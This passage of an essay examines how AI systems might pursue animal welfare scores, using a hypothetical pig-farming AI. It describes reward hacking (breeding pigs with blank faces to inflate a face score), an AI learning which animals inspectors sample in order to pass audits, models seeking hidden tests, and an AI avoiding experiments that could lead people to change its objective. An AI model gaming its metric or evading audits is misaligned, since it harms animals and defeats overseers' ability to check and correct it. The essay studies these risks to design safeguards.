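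Both views seem partly right. A hen's choice after trying two pens is a fact about her, as is a trout's choice after learning what the light means. The sceptical argument is much stronger for information that would require a new kind of mind. Researchers could look for the boundary between these cases by giving different hens the same experiences in different orders. If the hens end up making the same choices, they probably have a stable informed preference, but if their choices depend on the order, there may be no single answer to what a hen would want.

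Measured states can therefore substitute for extrapolated volition when the question is which floor or water depth an animal would choose after trying the alternatives. They also support Moret's assumption that animals want to escape intense pain, a desire that would probably survive most kinds of extrapolation. They can't show whether a hen would object to a painless death. Either people or the AI would have to make that ethical decision.

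### The case for using measurements anyway

The strongest argument for using imperfect measurements is that the alternative is usually human judgement, which is also imperfect, and people often have a stake in the answer. The anglerfish essay suggests that people invent justifications for how farms treat animals because they like meat, not because they like animal suffering. An AI that learned about hens only from human opinion could absorb those justifications. A hen's choices don't depend on the price of eggs, and they can contradict experts, as when hens preferred fine wire mesh to the floor a government committee had recommended.

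People choose the experiments and interpret the results, so human interests affect the measurements. But a biased reading of an experiment is easier to expose than a biased opinion, because someone else can repeat the experiment.

Several independent indicators are also harder to exploit than one. Suppose the pig company's AI uses the average of the face score and three other measures on the same scale, such as injuries, choices and willingness to play, and that the other three follow welfare exactly. Enrichment still raises the average by 3. Breeding pigs for blank faces raises the face score by 5 but lowers the other three measures by 1 each, so the average rises by only 0.5, and the AI chooses enrichment.

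A large enough flaw in one measure can still outweigh the rest in an average. If the AI could raise the face score by 20 while lowering each of the other three measures by 1, the average would rise by 4.25 and the AI would choose that action over enrichment. A rule that judged each action by the measure it improved least would block this, because the action would score −1.

Browning and Veit also recommend a few carefully chosen measures that capture different aspects of welfare, and don't expect researchers to have to keep adding more. For farm animals, the Scottish Government notes that less tail docking means less pain, but is better evidence of good welfare if bitten tails and other injuries don't increase. A comparison of wolves and dogs suggests that calls and facial expressions could complement each other in the same way. Hobkirk and Twiss recorded vocal signals in 40 percent of the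 dogs' interactions and reactions, compared with 25 percent for wolves, and suggest that dogs may use their voices to make up for less expressive faces.

Adding indicators helps much less if one change can affect them all. *Breeding for behavioural change in farm animals* warns that selecting against certain behaviours could produce unreactive animals, which it calls "zombies". Such a pig might grimace, squeal and fight less, and so do well on three measures that seem independent. The set should therefore include some measures on which a listless animal does badly, such as how hard it will work for a treat.

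### Doubt, audits and new experiments

One remedy is for the AI to treat the score as uncertain evidence about welfare. In the pig example, let *r* be the probability that breeding breaks the link between pigs' faces and their feelings. If the link holds, a rise of 5 in the score means that welfare really has risen by 5. If it breaks, welfare falls by 1. The expected change in welfare is

5(1 − *r*) − *r* = 5 − 6*r*.

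Enrichment reliably raises welfare by 3, so the AI should prefer it whenever *r* is above one third. The AI would often need only a rough estimate of *r*, because breeding animals for blank faces is an obvious reason to doubt a score based on faces.

The remedy fails if the AI doesn't consider the relevant doubt. *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains that ordinary statistical corrections can deal with regressional Goodhart effects, where the score is noisy, but help less with extremal effects, where optimization leads to conditions in which the old relationship between the score and the goal no longer holds. An AI that had learned *r* from farms with ordinary pigs might put it near zero and confidently breed pigs with blank faces. Even then, limiting how hard the AI optimizes gives some protection. For example, it could choose from the better half of familiar farming methods instead of searching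 for the highest score.

The same caution should apply to the formula that combines the measures. *Advancing the quantitative characterization of farm animal welfare* collected data from 74 pig-farming systems that account for 5 percent of UK production. Some choices in measuring welfare, such as how to combine its different aspects, will always be subjective, so the paper built several metrics and tested how farm rankings changed between them. An AI could run the same test on its own plans and distrust any plan that ranks first under only one formula.

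Another remedy is to hold back some measures for audit. The AI might use animals' faces and calls, while independent inspectors run choice tests and examine bones and injuries on a sample of animals. If the comfort score rises but the inspectors find no improvement, something is probably wrong. The separation has to be strict, because models in Gui's experiment went looking for hidden tests. An AI that controlled the barn could learn which pigs the inspectors usually sample and treat those better.

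Audits also become less reliable with repeated use. A company that retrains its AI after each failed audit until the AI passes is selecting for whatever satisfies the inspectors, much like the AI that proposed 50 plans. The company would need new measures from time to time, and welfare science has few good ones in reserve. Audits can also come too late. Thousands of the expressionless pigs might already exist by the time inspectors discovered the problem.

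New experiments can catch such a problem earlier. Before changing the whole herd, the AI could ask researchers to study a few of the new pigs when they needed surgery anyway, and check whether a painkiller changed their faces as it does in ordinary pigs. Suppose *r* is one quarter. Without the experiment, the AI would choose breeding, for an expected gain of 5 − 1.5 = 3.5. If the experiment reliably shows whether the link holds, the AI can breed when it does and enrich the pens when it doesn't, for an expected gain of

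(0.75 × 5) + (0.25 × 3) = 4.5.

The experiment is therefore worth up to one extra point of welfare per pig, minus any harm it causes. A real experiment would be less reliable. An AI that chose its own experiments might also favour ones likely to support its plan, so independent researchers should design them.

This remedy works only if the AI treats the score as evidence of welfare. An AI whose objective was the score itself would gain nothing by learning that the score had stopped tracking welfare. It would have reason to avoid the experiment, since the result might lead people to change the score.

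### How specific the goal should be

If a welfare score makes a dangerous objective, designers could give an AI a broader goal, such as compassion for animals, and let it decide what that requires. How broad the goal should be became a subject of debate in 2026. In a newsletter post on what an animal-aligned AI would be aligned to, Anima International places the options on a spectrum. Principles such as compassion and fairness are at one end, and fixed outcomes, such as replacing all animal farming with cultivated meat, are at the other. A goal in between is to maximize wellbeing, assuming that a minute of excruciating pain is as bad as 100 hours of annoying pain.

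The post favours specifying broad values and leaving the details to more capable future AIs, because fixing a wrong answer in advance could do enormous harm if a wiser AI would have found a better one. It gives 98 percent confidence to the claim that AIs should treat animals as sentient, 85 percent to the claim that they should work to reduce suffering and increase happiness, and 70 percent to the claim that they should work to abolish slaughter for food, clothing and research. But the post doesn't assume that intelligence alone will produce concern for animals, since many intelligent people have little. It therefore calls for research into "minimum viable values", the smallest set that would reliably lead an AI to build a good future for animals.

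Broad values, however, may not determine what an AI does. Dickens observes in *I used to think aligned ASI would be good for all sentient beings* that companies now give their models something like a list of virtues, and that nobody knows how a superintelligent AI would trade them off against each other. A team in a project incubator run by Sentient Futures, a group that brings people into work on AI and animals, found that most current models call animal welfare important when asked. The models differed most in whether they would stand up for animals when doing so required a real sacrifice or the user objected.

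The post suggests training models on many practical cases that people feel confident about, such as whether a purchasing agent should pay somewhat more for higher-welfare eggs. The models would infer a general policy from these cases. Nobody knows whether that policy would extend sensibly to questions such as whether to end predation, which the training cases couldn't cover because people don't yet know the right answers.

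It is also unclear whether an AI needs to learn about animals specifically. Anima International's *Aligning AI to Animal Welfare* asks whether concern for animals would follow from teaching AIs to be responsible moral agents in general. The essay with the anglerfish finds the case for animal-specific work fairly weak, partly because cultivated meat will probably replace factory farming. But it warns that companies might train models to be indifferent to animals to avoid annoying users, and that this indifference could spread to their other values. One commenter objects that AI safety researchers too often assume an aligned AI will care about animals because some humans do. The commenter thinks the assumption is probably correct but that too much depends on it.

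Some evidence suggests that teaching a model concern for animals can increase its concern in general. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, a small language model trained on documents about concern for animals scored 55.7 percent on a test of how models reason about harm to animals, while a similar model trained on documents about urban density scored 44.8 percent. The first model also showed more compassion towards people on a separate test. These results don't show whether general moral training increases concern for animals, which a company relying on that training would need to know.

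A precise number is most dangerous when the AI maximizes it. An exchange rate between kinds of pain would affect every decision, although nobody has measured one, and comparing species would require another. Precise limits are safer, such as a rule against keeping hens on bare wire. Compliance is easy to check, and an AI gains nothing by doing more than the rule requires. It seems better to combine a broad goal of caring about animals' interests with a few such limits, and to keep the measurements outside the goal as evidence that researchers can correct.

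Someone still has to decide when to correct a welfare measure. Anima International's post assumes that humans will eventually leave such decisions to AIs, because human involvement would make the decisions worse. A commenter replies that an AI could be much better at predicting consequences without being entitled to choose the values. The author accepts part of this, but expects people to get so used to deferring to AIs that they will give up control even where they would have wanted to keep it. If that happens, people may no longer check whether pigs whose faces look calm are in pain.
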